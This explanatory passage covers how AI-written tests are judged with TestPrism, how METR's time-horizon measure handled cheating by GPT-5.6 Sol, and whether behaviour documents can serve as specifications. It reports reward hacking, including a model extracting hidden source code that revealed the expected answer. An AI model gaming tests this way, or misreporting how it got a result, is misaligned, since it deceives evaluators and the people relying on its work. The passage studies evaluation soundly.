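OpenAI's findings suggest that a set of tests should be judged on several correct programs and on incorrect ones. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind EMBERS) does this for tests written by AI agents. Each of its 300 tasks comes with five valid programs, including the reference solution, and five invalid ones, all hidden from the agent. The agent's tests succeed on a task only if they fail the original, unrepaired program, accept all five valid programs and reject all five invalid ones. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the tests must be both complete and sound, at least for these ten programs.

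Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had the best results. Its tests succeeded on 59.67% of the tasks when Li and colleagues checked them against only the original program and the reference solution, but on 28.00% when they used all ten programs. The tests for 95 of the 300 tasks therefore passed the smaller check but failed the larger one. Strictness alone did not help, since tests by another model, GLM 5.3, rejected 86% of the invalid programs but accepted only half of the valid alternatives, and succeeded on just 11% of the tasks.

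Many of the bad tests left out a specific case. One set of tests for a poker program never compared a straight from ace to five with three of a kind, so it accepted a program that treated the straight as a worthless hand.

The score depends on the number of programs as well as the quality of the tests, since each extra program is another chance to fail. On 50 of the tasks, the average for six models fell from 49% with the reference solution alone to 23% with 15 programs. A score of 28% is therefore specific to these ten programs, and a larger collection would probably give a lower one. The labels also depend on the quality of the original benchmarks' tests. A program counted as valid if it passed the tests from its task's original benchmark, and some tasks came from the SWE-bench family. Two experts removed tasks whose tests worried them, but any narrow test they missed would have caused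 a correct program to be labelled invalid.

Li and colleagues looked for disagreements between models, as DeepXplore did, but used them to improve the tests. Several agents each wrote a set of tests and a repair of the program, and then each agent's tests ran on the others' repairs. If a test rejected another agent's repair, either the test was too strict or the repair was wrong. A reviewing agent helped decide which by checking the tests against the stated requirements. With three agents, the method raised the success rate from 21.00% to 27.67% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 22.67% to 29.00% for Kimi K3.

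### When cheating counts as success

An agent can also pass a good test in a way that the test's authors did not want. METR had to decide how to score such cases when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

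*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

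| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. A higher success rate on long tasks keeps the fitted curve high for longer, which raises the time horizon.

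METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The lowest figure is below 16 hours, but it depends on how many cheating runs METR detected, since any it missed count as successes.

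Even if evaluators could detect all cheating, they would still have to decide how to count it. An employer who wants to know how often the model does the job as asked should treat cheating as failure. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the resulting figure of 11.3 hours may understate its ability. The highest figure counts cheating as success, though the shortcuts the model used may not exist outside the test. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar runs where it did not cheat, which would be wrong if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

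The shape of the curve also adds uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about two to 30 minutes. Increasing a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

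Some of the cheating also depended on a fault in the test. Leaving the expected answer where a model can read it is an ordinary mistake that the test's developers can fix. METR had already changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on. Fixing the test doesn't settle whether the model also failed, because that depends on what it was supposed to do when it found the answer. METR notes that the instructions and their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

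### Behaviour documents as specifications

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave in general, and these could supply the missing requirement. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026.

These documents settle some cases that would otherwise be arguable. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of a business that uses the model, then the requests of that business's customers. So if the depot tells its model to discuss only deliveries and a customer asks for a poem, a polite refusal is not a failure. Both companies also rule out a few things completely, such as helping someone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Both ask for honesty too, so a model that copies a hidden answer and then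 claims to have worked it out has failed, even if nobody wrote a rule against copying for that task.

Much of the rest is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's constitution says that it generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. That is sensible for a system that handles requests nobody foresaw, but it makes the document a poor oracle. Nobody can specify tact, or how much warning to give about a risky hobby, in the mathematical form DeepMind had in mind. A tester can ask a second model to judge each reply against the document, but that model will make mistakes too, and people may disagree about what the document requires. A model that follows the document perfectly could also harm people the developer overlooked, as the delivery robots did.

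Suppose the depot has told its model not to discuss damage, and a customer asks whether a parcel got wet. The records show that it did. If the model replies that the parcel stayed dry, it fails under either company's document. If it gives only the delivery date, the reply is harder to judge, because the model has followed the depot's instruction and said nothing false, but the customer may well conclude that the parcel is fine.
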